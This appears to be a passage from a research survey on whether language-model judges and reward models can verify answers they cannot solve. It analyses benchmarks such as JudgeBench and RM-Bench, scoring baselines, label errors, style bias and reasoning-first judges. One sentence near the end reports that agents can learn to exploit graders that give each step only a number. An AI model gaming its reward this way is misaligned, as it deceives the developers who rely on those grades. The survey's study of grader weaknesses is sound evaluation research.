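The weaker generators often made mistakes that a verifier could spot without solving the problem. One problem asked for the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and gave a probability of 1. GPT-4.1-mini checked a large sample of wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in wrong answers from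 stronger generators. The strongest generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

This result narrows the incapacity view without refuting it. A verifier can reject a self-contradictory solution to a problem it could never solve. It needs to be better at the problem than the generator only when the wrong answer is coherent, and improving the generator makes more of its wrong answers coherent. The prompt did not seem to matter much, because Zhou and colleagues found the same two patterns when they told the verifier to solve the problem first. The patterns also held for a larger Qwen model and for two Qwen models that reasoned at length before the verdict, although these two reasoning models caught more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones.

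### Whether solving ability is the cause

Zhou and colleagues also found that the models that solved the most problems were generally the best verifiers. This does not show that solving ability made them good at verifying, because larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most tasks. The two abilities would rise together even if neither helped the other.

The correlation between solving and verifying also varied with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. Chance is 50 per cent. On problems that the 15 models solved in 40 to 50 per cent of attempts, the correlation was above 0.9. But on harder mathematics problems, which the models overall solved in 20 to 30 per cent of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B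 about 40 per cent, and both had a balanced accuracy of around 70 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues interpret this to mean that solving ability helps only above some threshold, which none of their models reached on these problems. They may be right, but the results would look the same if solving ability made no difference to verification on hard problems, and only tests of stronger models could show which explanation is correct. On the hardest problems, using a better verifier made little difference. When GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each filtered a generator's answers, both raised the share of correct ones by 10 percentage points or less.

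Solving ability was not enough for accurate verification on the easiest mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. Some verifiers evidently accepted wrong answers to problems they could solve, as GPT-4 had done in 2023 when it was misled by the answers it was judging.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found a case in which a model that was better at solving problems was worse at judging answers to them. They gave eight models pairs of answers to mathematics problems and asked whether both answers were correct, neither was, or only the first or the second. Qwen 2.5 72B solved the problems best. But when exactly one answer was correct, the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B identified it more often on all three sets of problems. On competition mathematics, it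 did so 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the 72B model.

The judges in this experiment also tended to favour the answer from the stronger of the two models. When only the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing among the four verdicts at random. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70 to 75 per cent of the judges' verdicts from simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, without checking the mathematics.

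That explanation is plausible, but a judge's inability to solve the problems could produce the same pattern. A question that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right is probably unusual, and a judge that is also a strong model may make the same mistake. In the simple model above, q would be high and p low for these questions. The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from style and how much from shared mistakes.

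The comparison on JudgeBench leaves similar room for doubt. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored higher as judges than as solvers, and Gemini, the weakest solver, had the largest gap in favour of judging. It solved 21 of the 56 mathematics problems but picked the correct answer in 36 of the pairs. If it had judged those 21 correctly and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 30. The extra six could be luck, or Gemini may have recognised some correct solutions that it would not have found itself.

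These experiments compare different models or different problems, so other things change along with solving ability. Giving a judge the correct answer tests the incapacity view more directly, because it changes what the judge knows about the question without changing its other abilities.

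## The view that the low scores come from how pairs are chosen and scored

On this view, much of the shortfall in the 2024 scores comes from the tests themselves, whereas the incapacity view takes those scores as a fair measure of how well judges recognise correct answers. JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as errors, uses questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, includes only 42 coding pairs, and takes its answer keys from older tests. Other tests contain pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished than the correct one. Each of these features can distort the measurement of a judge's ability to spot errors, some much more than others.

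### Chance under two-order scoring

Tan and colleagues compare their judges with a random-guessing baseline of 50 per cent. However, their scoring rule credits a judge for two correct verdicts or for one correct verdict and a tie, which implies several different baselines that they do not work out. Judges that know nothing about the answers would get the following scores under this rule.

| How the judge chooses | Expected score, per cent |
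|---|---|
| Always the answer shown first | 0 |
| Always a tie | 0 |
| A fresh coin toss in each order | 25 |
| At random among the Arena-Hard prompt's five options | 32 |
| At random among first, second and tie | 33 |
| By an irrelevant rule that picks the same answer in both orders | 50 |

A judge that guesses by coin toss is right half the time in each order, so it is right in both orders a quarter of the time. If it chooses at random among three verdicts, including a tie, it picks the correct answer twice with probability 1/9 and picks it once with a tie with probability 2/9, for a total of 1/3. The Arena-Hard prompt offers two degrees of preference for each answer plus a tie, so the total for random guessing is 8/25. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct reaches 50 per cent only if it picks the same answer in both orders for an irrelevant reason, such as the answer's layout.

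Claude 3 Haiku's overall score of 33.14 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 26.19 per cent on coding are close to the 32 per cent that random choice gives with the same prompt, although they look much worse than guessing. GPT-4o scored 50.86 per cent with a plain prompt that did not allow ties, about twice what tossing a coin would score with that prompt.

The rule mixes how often a judge contradicts itself with how often it is right when it does not. For a judge that never calls a tie,

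score = (1 − contradiction rate) × share correct among consistent verdicts

Skywork's smaller judge gave contradictory verdicts on 66 of the 350 pairs and got 187 of the other 284 right, or 66 per cent, compared with its published score of 53.43. Tan and colleagues give contradiction rates for the fine-tuned judges but not for GPT-4o, which got 178 pairs right with the plain prompt. If GPT-4o's verdicts were contradictory on only a tenth of the pairs, it was consistently wrong on 137, and guessing would rarely produce a split of 178 to 137. If they were contradictory on a quarter, the rate Norman and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B, 68 per cent of its consistent verdicts were right. Unless its verdicts were almost never contradictory, GPT-4o had some ability to recognise correct answers.

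Tan and colleagues also compare judges directly with reward models, whose chance level is always 50 per cent. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.29 per cent, and the Llama model it was built from scored 40.86 per cent as a judge, a difference they call a huge margin. However, the two scores are on different scales. Adding half the contradiction rate to the score of a judge that never calls a tie puts it on the reward models' scale, because each contradictory pair contains one right verdict. Skywork's smaller judge, built from the same Llama model, then scores 62.86 per cent, almost the same as the reward model. A rough estimate for the plain Llama judge can use the 37 per cent contradiction rate that Norman and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 8B, a model of the same size. At that rate, and ignoring ties, Llama would score about 59 per cent, which is 3 points behind the reward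 model instead of 21.

A defender of two-order scoring can reply that a judge has failed to judge the answers if its verdict depends on their order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treat consistency as a measure of quality in its own right. They had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. In the hard version, where a single model had written all six answers, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Many of those questions came from ordinary chatbot users and may have several equally good answers, so a changed verdict can reflect a near tie. That explanation doesn't apply to JudgeBench pairs, in which one answer is wrong.

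The defender is right that a contradictory verdict is useless to anyone who has to choose between two particular answers, but over many comparisons it does less harm than a consistent mistake. If the order of the answers is random, contradictory verdicts favour the right and the wrong answer equally often, so they average out. Counting contradictory verdicts and consistent mistakes alike as errors hides this difference.

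Averaging adds a smaller distortion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 59.8 per cent on JudgeBench, 3 points above the original figure for the same verdicts, because it weights the four subjects equally although they have different numbers of pairs. The 80.0 per cent for Skywork's 2025 reward model is also an average across subjects, and weighting every pair equally gives 78.6 per cent.

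### Questions chosen because GPT-4o was unsure

To measure how much their choice of questions had disadvantaged GPT-4o, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer, which produced 270 pairs. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 per cent on its own. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6 per cent on its own pairs to 53.9 per cent on Claude's, which made it the best judge of Claude's pairs. Other models' scores also changed, but Tan and colleagues report that the gaps between them stayed similar. The Claude version has a higher proportion of knowledge pairs, but this explains only about one percentage point of each fall.

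These four scores allow a rough estimate of how much a model loses by judging its own answers. If the loss is the same for both models, and Claude's pairs are harder than GPT-4o's by the same amount for every judge, then Claude's fall of 19.5 points is the sum of the two effects and GPT-4o's fall of 2.7 points is the difference between them. This gives a loss of about 8 points from judging one's own answers and about 11 from the harder pairs. Without the first loss, GPT-4o would have scored about 65 per cent on JudgeBench, level with Claude. Because there are so few pairs, the 8-point estimate could be wrong by as much as 6 points in either direction.

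The second number is evidence against the measurement view. Removing GPT-4o's handicap raises its score, but every model scores lower when Claude writes the pairs instead of GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues think Claude's pairs were harder because Claude is the stronger reasoner and its mistakes are less obvious. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found when they varied the generator.

Whether the selection is a flaw also depends on how the judge is used. GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect answers to only about a quarter of the exam questions that Tan and colleagues tried. The low scores don't show how well judges do on the rest, so they matter less to someone who uses a judge to rank chatbots of very different strength. In GRPO training, however, a policy can learn to be more correct only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and JudgeBench keeps this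 kind of question. If developers also use the policy or a closely related model as the judge, testing GPT-4o on its own answers to such questions is realistic.

### Small samples

The 95 per cent margin of error for a score p on n pairs is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For scores near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 points on the whole test, 8 on the knowledge pairs, 10 on reasoning, 13 on mathematics and 15 on coding. GPT-4o's coding scores of 61.90 and 59.52 per cent with its two prompts differ by one pair, and a judge following an irrelevant but consistent rule could get either score by chance. Differences between subjects may also be due to chance, especially when one of the subjects is coding.

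Sampling error alone cannot explain why so many graders scored low, because it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. All the graders were scored on the same pairs, though, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered every score. But GPT-4o scored even lower on the enlarged set of knowledge pairs, where the margin of error is under 4 points.

### Wrong labels

A judge can also lose points for being right when the answer key is wrong. Wrong labels cost good judges far more than poor ones. If a test reverses a share e of its labels at random, a judge that is truly right on a share a of the pairs, giving one verdict on each, will appear to be right on

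a − e(2a − 1)

If 6 per cent of labels are reversed, a perfect judge scores 94 per cent, a judge with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores about 76, and a guesser still scores 50. For the 80 per cent judge to score 56.57 per cent, as GPT-4o did, about 39 per cent of the labels would have to be wrong.

Error rates in the source material are far lower than that. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection that MMLU-Pro is based on, contain errors. These errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with several correct answers. The rate varies by subject, and in virology 57 per cent of the questions examined were faulty. MMLU-Pro's error rate may differ because its developers filtered the older collection.

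Choosing questions that models find hard can concentrate labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this in image-recognition test sets made up of pictures that models had failed on. By its main estimates, around 40 per cent of the labels in the sample it checked were wrong. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates artificial conversations for testing judges, tells its annotators to start with the pairs that nearly all judges miss or that split the judges evenly, because those are the most likely to be mislabeled.

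The image result probably overstates the danger for JudgeBench, which does not select questions that the model always fails. If a question's answer key is wrong and GPT-4o always gives the true answer, JudgeBench marks every attempt incorrect and drops the question. The question stays in only if GPT-4o sometimes gives the wrong answer listed in the key. An ambiguous question is more likely to stay in, because a model may alternate between two defensible answers.

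A direct check of JudgeBench's labels supports this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. One team member, who could see neither the labels nor the verdicts, re-examined every JudgeBench pair that either judge had got wrong. The two judges disagreed on 69 of these pairs. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on 11. On another 15 pairs, both judges had gone against the label. The reviewer agreed with the label on four of them and with the judges on one, and could not decide on ten.

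By these counts, the reviewer failed to confirm between 22 and 32 of the 350 labels, or 6 to 9 per cent, and was undecided about most of those. One reviewer's doubts about hard questions do not prove the labels wrong, and the check would miss a wrong label that both judges shared. Even so, 6 to 9 per cent is far below the 39 per cent needed. The same procedure did find serious problems in HaluEval, a test of whether judges notice made-up facts. There, the evidence did not support the labels for 24 of the 26 answers that both judges supposedly misjudged.

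Answers that are right for the wrong reasons are harder to rule out. A model that guesses among ten options will sometimes pick the right letter after a faulty argument, and JudgeBench labels that answer correct. A judge that checks only the reasoning may then find both answers bad and have no basis for choosing. Tan and colleagues checked only the final answers, so the number of such pairs is unknown. High scores by later judges do not rule out such pairs, because a judge that solves the question itself can pick the right letter without examining the argument.

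### Style that points to the wrong answer

Some graders score below 50 per cent even without two-order scoring. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how far style is responsible. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. For chat, it inserted factual errors into good answers. Further pairs covered safety. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points.

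Each answer has three versions, so a correct answer can be paired with an incorrect one in nine ways. The pairs are "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the best average, choosing the correct answer in 89.0 per cent of the easy pairs, 74.7 per cent of the normal ones and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. It scored 28.4 per cent on hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7 per cent on hard pairs in code.

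For example, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that said the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to the same wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

A reward model that scores 28.4 per cent on more than 500 mathematics problems, well below chance, must be responding to something that goes with the wrong answer. Here that misleading cue is length and formatting. The reward models' very low scores on KUDGE's hard pairs also pointed to a misleading cue, but it was unknown. A grader that scores well below chance may still be able to recognise correct answers when the cue is absent. A score close to 50 per cent can have the same cause. If a reward model gives equal weight to correctness and elaborate style, the two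 cancel out when they conflict, and the model appears to be guessing. Skywork's 46.6 per cent on hard pairs fits this description, since it did much better when the styles matched.

The cue can also have the opposite effect. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, scored 57.5 per cent on easy pairs and 69.4 on hard ones, so it seems to have favoured plainer answers. A cue that goes with correct answers raises scores. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". Some of the drop from 97 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning pairs to 64 on JudgeBench may therefore come from inflated RewardBench scores.

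The style bias seems to come largely from training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that Skywork's 2025 reward model, built from the same Llama model as the one that scored 46.6 per cent but trained on 26 million curated pairs, reached 86.5 per cent on hard pairs. It also rose to 95.0 per cent on normal pairs, so it was better at judging content as well as less swayed by style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a different model on Skywork's older data and got 42.4 per cent on hard pairs, close to the 2024 results.

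Style explains much less on JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers in each pair and their average lengths are almost identical. Li and colleagues found that, in pairs with clearly unequal lengths, JEV chose the longer answer 46 per cent of the time, and the longer answer was correct 50 per cent of the time. On the 169 pairs with answers of similar length, JEV was still 19 points behind GPT-6. Style affected JEV more in their RM-Bench results, where its accuracy fell from 85.4 per cent with matching styles to 76.6 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8 to 90.1 per cent.

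RM-Bench's hard pairs also deliberately set a correct answer against a wrong one that is longer or better formatted. In ordinary samples from one model, wrong answers need not have this advantage, and a bias towards style would then add noise without pushing accuracy below 50 per cent. This may not hold in training, because the policy can learn to write in whatever style the grader rewards.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

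Norman and colleagues argue that accuracy makes judges look better than they are, because some of their agreement with the labels would occur by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels, and p_e is the share expected to agree if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs and the judge may not call a tie. Then p_e is 0.5 however often the judge picks the first answer, and the formula becomes

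κ = 2p_o − 1

Taken at face value, an accuracy of 56.57 per cent corresponds to a kappa of 0.13, and 64.29 per cent to 0.29.

On balanced pairs, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is accuracy. It is accuracy on another scale, and it is lower than accuracy by the error rate, 1 − p_o. Norman and colleagues report that accuracy exceeded kappa by an average of about 24 points on JudgeBench, and they present this gap as a sign that accuracy misleads. But the judges' average error rate on JudgeBench was about 21 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap. Kappa is more useful when the labels are unbalanced, since a verifier that rejects every answer gets a kappa of 0 however high its accuracy.

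The baseline matters more than the formula. GPT-4o's score of 56.57 is 13 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score if guessing is set at 50 per cent, but 36 per cent of the way if it is set at the 32 per cent that random choice gives with GPT-4o's prompt. Using the 50 per cent baseline assumes that every contradiction is a failure to know, while using the 32 per cent baseline assumes that the judge made a new random guess whenever it was unsure.

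### The shortfall after these corrections

A rough calculation for GPT-4o combines these effects. If it contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, scoring single verdicts would raise its result from 56.57 per cent to about 67. It scored 66.7 per cent in the 2026 re-test with one verdict per pair, though with a different prompt and without counting ties. Removing the disadvantage of judging its own answers adds about 8 points, and allowing for doubtful labels adds perhaps 3 more. GPT-4o would then be right on somewhat more than three-quarters of pairs, with a wide margin of error. That is far above chance, but a judge that is wrong on more than a fifth of pairs is still a poor substitute for an answer key.

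Some of the correction also applies only to particular uses. A developer who trains a model on its own verdicts cannot avoid the handicap of having it judge its own answers. As generators improve, the pairs they produce also become harder for every judge.

Differences between judges on the same test most clearly show the limits of the measurement view. Li and colleagues gave 15 language-model judges the same 350 pairs, in the same order and with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with 64.0 per cent of the labels, and GPT-6 Astra with 93.1 per cent. Because the doubtful labels and the selection of questions were the same for both, most of the 29-point difference must come from the judges.

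## The view that judges which reason first overcome the problem

GPT-4o did somewhat better on JudgeBench when it had to write its own answer before comparing the two it was judging. Developers have taken this much further with reasoning judges, which they train to write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. In it, the judge can solve the problem, test both answers against the result and go back over its own mistakes. On the optimistic view, this overcomes the weakness that the 2024 tests exposed, because even if a judge often has to solve the problem itself, it usually will when given enough room to reason.

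### Reasoning models on the 2024 pairs

Tan and colleagues also ran reasoning models on JudgeBench, with the same Arena-Hard prompt and two-order scoring they used for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Scores are in per cent.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
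| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 | 73.14 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 66.23 | 79.59 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 75.43 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99 | 69.39 | 83.93 | 83.33 | 70.57 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.34 | 86.73 | 85.71 | 92.86 | 76.57 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

The o3-mini results are the best evidence for this view, because only the amount of reasoning changes. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got credit for 36 more of the 350 pairs than at low effort, and 20 of those were logic puzzles. It also got credit for all 42 coding pairs at high effort, whereas four of the five reward models had scored exactly 50 per cent on coding.

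Knowledge questions remained the weakest subject for every reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on them than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length and got 62.34 per cent. This is probably because a judge can solve a puzzle by trying more possibilities, but more reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned.

These results show that judges in 2024 were limited partly by how much they reasoned before giving a verdict. The results are also consistent with the claim that judges cannot check what they cannot solve, since models that reason at length also tend to solve more puzzles and programming problems.

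### Scores from 2026

In a preprint by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4 per cent on JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6 per cent, with kappas of 0.841 and 0.875 respectively. GPT-5.4 agreed with 81.2 per cent of the labels and had a kappa of 0.606, while GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.309.

Two-order scoring would hardly lower the top two scores. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Gemini changed its verdict on 2.0 per cent of pairs and Opus on 2.2 per cent. Two-order scoring would lower each model's score by half that rate, or about one point. GPT-5.4 changed 10.5 per cent of its verdicts and would lose about five points.

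These scores support the optimistic view less than they seem to, because Norman and colleagues switched off or capped reasoning in most of the models that have it. GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, Gemini could use only 128 reasoning tokens, and the Claude models ran in their default mode without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 would probably have scored higher with reasoning on. The Gemini and Opus results show that strong 2026 models can judge the 2024 pairs with little or no hidden reasoning. This may be because they have more knowledge, do some of the working in the visible reply, or had the pairs in their training data.

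The preprint describes JudgeBench as covering creative writing and analysis, but the benchmark's subjects besides mathematics and coding are knowledge and reasoning. Gemini's two figures also do not match. On balanced pairs, a kappa of 0.841 corresponds to an accuracy of about 92 per cent, so the 96.4 per cent may leave out pairs on which Gemini gave no clear verdict. The preprint is not the only source of very high scores, however. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro on JudgeBench's coding problems.

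### How developers train a reasoning judge

General reasoning models such as o3-mini can act as judges with only a prompt. Developers have also trained models specifically to reason about verdicts, using a method much like the one for training models to solve mathematics problems.

Training such a judge starts with pairs of answers where the developers know which is better. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 pairs. About 5,000 came from competition mathematics, where the worse answer was one that did not reach the known result. The other 17,000 used prompts from chatbot users, which had no answer key. For these, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version. That reply served as the worse answer because it fitted the original request badly.

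The judge then reads a pair and writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. A program gives a reward of 1 to every verdict that matches the label and 0 to the rest. GRPO makes the reasoning that led to right verdicts more likely and the reasoning behind wrong ones less likely. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a similar method with rewards of +1 and −1, which has the same effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

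This reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that writes a worthless argument and then guesses still gets the reward half the time. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and added a reward that the judge gets only if both verdicts are right, to reduce the reward for guessing or always preferring the first answer.

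During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, compare both answers with that reference and recheck whether they are correct. It learned by itself to do what the Arena-Hard prompt instructs a judge to do.

Some of the ability comes from earlier training. The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* started from versions of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. *RM-R1* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with and without prior distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning that a stronger model has written. Without distillation, training became unstable near the end. The paper also tested reasoning budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and longer reasoning improved the results.

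*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that can grade one or more answers at a time. For each question, it writes principles, critiques the answers against them and derives scores from the critiques. It can do this several times in parallel and combine the scores by voting. Adding a "meta" reward model improves on plain voting.

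Voting over 32 sampled verdicts per pair raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter J1 only from 72.9 to 73.7 per cent on the correctness pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations. If each verdict had an independent 72.9 per cent chance of being right on every pair, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. J1 evidently repeats the same wrong verdict on most of the pairs it misjudges, so more samples cannot correct most of its mistakes.

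### Trained judges and ordinary reward models

J1 did much better on JudgeBench than the models it came from. Under a strict two-order rule, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.0 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for its starting model. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than both versions in the same tests, at 68.9 per cent.

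Long reasoning did not help every model on JudgeBench. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and this version scored 46.0 per cent, slightly below plain Llama. On the correctness pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where judges see each pair in only one order, it scored 71.1 per cent to plain Llama's 65.7. The fine-tuning may have made it better at finding the correct answer but also more likely to change its verdict when the two answers are swapped.

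J1 is hard to compare with ordinary reward models, which output only a score, because chance on JudgeBench is different for the two kinds of grader. Skywork's 2024 reward model, also built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 62.29 per cent. The smaller J1 would match it on a common scale only if it contradicted itself on about 41 per cent of pairs, which seems too many for a judge trained to be consistent, so it is probably the worse of the two. The larger J1 would match Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model (64.29 per cent) if it contradicted itself on only about 9 per cent of pairs.

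Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of grader would score about 50 per cent by guessing. The table pairs each trained judge with an ordinary reward model of similar size and gives their scores in per cent.

| Test | Trained judge | Score | Ordinary reward model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, all five correctness sets | J1, 8B | 59.2 | Armo, 8B | 61.2 |
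| Same | J1, 70B | 72.9 | Athene-RM, 70B | 69 |
| Same | DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 59.8 | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27B | 66.7 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, three sets (MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA) | Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 80.7 | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27B | 66.3 |
| RewardBench | RM-R1, 32B | 90.9 | Skywork, 27B | 94.3 |

The ordinary reward model scores higher in three of the five rows. The comparison is particularly clear for DeepSeek-GRM because DeepSeek trained it and the ordinary DeepSeek-BTRM on the same number of pairs. Even with 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2 per cent. Writing a critique before the score therefore does not by itself make a model a better grader.

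The Reward Reasoning Model has the largest lead. Part of that lead comes from starting with a reasoning model, which the ordinary reward model did not. *Reward Reasoning Model* itself compares the model with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which makes the lead look far larger because Skywork's model scored 48.6 per cent on the three sets, well below DeepSeek-BTRM.

The lead of judges that reason first is also uneven across subjects. The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model chose the correct answer in 94.3 per cent of the MATH pairs but only 67.4 per cent of the GPQA pairs, which cover graduate-level science. The larger J1 scored 65.9 per cent on GPQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 63 per cent on GPQA in 2024 without being trained to reason before judging, so the new methods had gained only a few points there.

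*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) extends the approach from single answers to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. It argues that earlier graders for agents gave each step only a number, which agents can learn to exploit and which does not help them correct complex flaws in their reasoning.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Most comparisons between judges that reason first and judges that do not also compare different models. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a cleaner comparison, with a second set of judges, called DirectJudge, that were trained from the same starting models on the same data but give their verdicts immediately. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which contains mathematics and code, the larger model scored 98.3 per cent with reasoning and 90.9 without, and the smaller one scored 90.0 and 79.5.

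Elsewhere the benefit disappeared or reversed. With reasoning, the larger judge scored 81.1 per cent on difficult chat prompts, down from 85.1 without it, and the smaller judge scored 80.7 per cent on safety prompts, down from 85.5. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge can derive the right answer.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen 3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on and off. They ran the models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. Switching reasoning on raised the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 77.06 to 96.08 per cent on mathematics and code. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 65.79 to 86.92 per cent, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 51.53 to 70.32 per cent.

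The gain also took relatively little computation. On these pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times as much computation when it reasoned as when it gave a direct verdict. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt used almost nine times as much and raised accuracy only to 79.15 per cent. Combining three direct verdicts used three times as much and raised it to 77.77 per cent. Reasoning also made this model less sensitive to the order of the answers. On a sample of mathematics and code pairs, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 76.44 to 96.40 per cent.

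Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed slightly below chance on difficult chat prompts, scoring 46.60 per cent with reasoning and 44.52 without. On safety prompts, a detailed list of criteria worked better than reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.34 per cent with the list and 87.70 with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety mainly means applying a specific policy.

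The experiment cleanly isolates the effect of reasoning, but on fairly easy material. Ordinary reward models had already scored up to 97 per cent on the reasoning section of RewardBench in 2024, so the result shows that reasoning lets a small judge catch up with them. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, in grading proofs, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B a great deal but Google's Gemini hardly at all.

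### Judging newer code

CodeJudgeBench is a harder test because stronger models wrote its answers. Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 programming contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several programs for each problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. As in JudgeBench, the team kept only problems for which the same model had written both correct and incorrect programs, and paired one of each.

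These made up 2,103 of the 5,352 pairs. In another 2,409, the judges chose between two repairs of a faulty program, and in the remaining 840, between two test cases for a problem, only one of which gave the right output. The judges could not run code or declare a tie. Jiang and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Of the 26 judges, the nine that did not reason at length all averaged below 60 per cent over the three tasks, and the 17 that did all averaged above 62. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 82.12 per cent, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 79.93. Qwen 3 8B scored 65.60, ahead of two 70-billion-parameter judges that were fine-tuned for judging but did not reason at length. The general-purpose models that did not reason at length had also written their own solution first, as the prompt required, so a brief attempt at the problem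 was not enough to match the judges that reasoned at length.

Many of the reasoning models were newer than the others, but the difference also appears between closely related models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which does not reason at length, averaged 57.20 per cent. A model of the same size, which DeepSeek built by training Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning, averaged 67.70 per cent.

Further training as a judge did not help that model. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which was built from it, averaged only 62.60 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code and focused on general human preferences. RM-R1 still did better than AceCodeRM-32B, an ordinary reward model trained specifically on code, which averaged 55.30 per cent.

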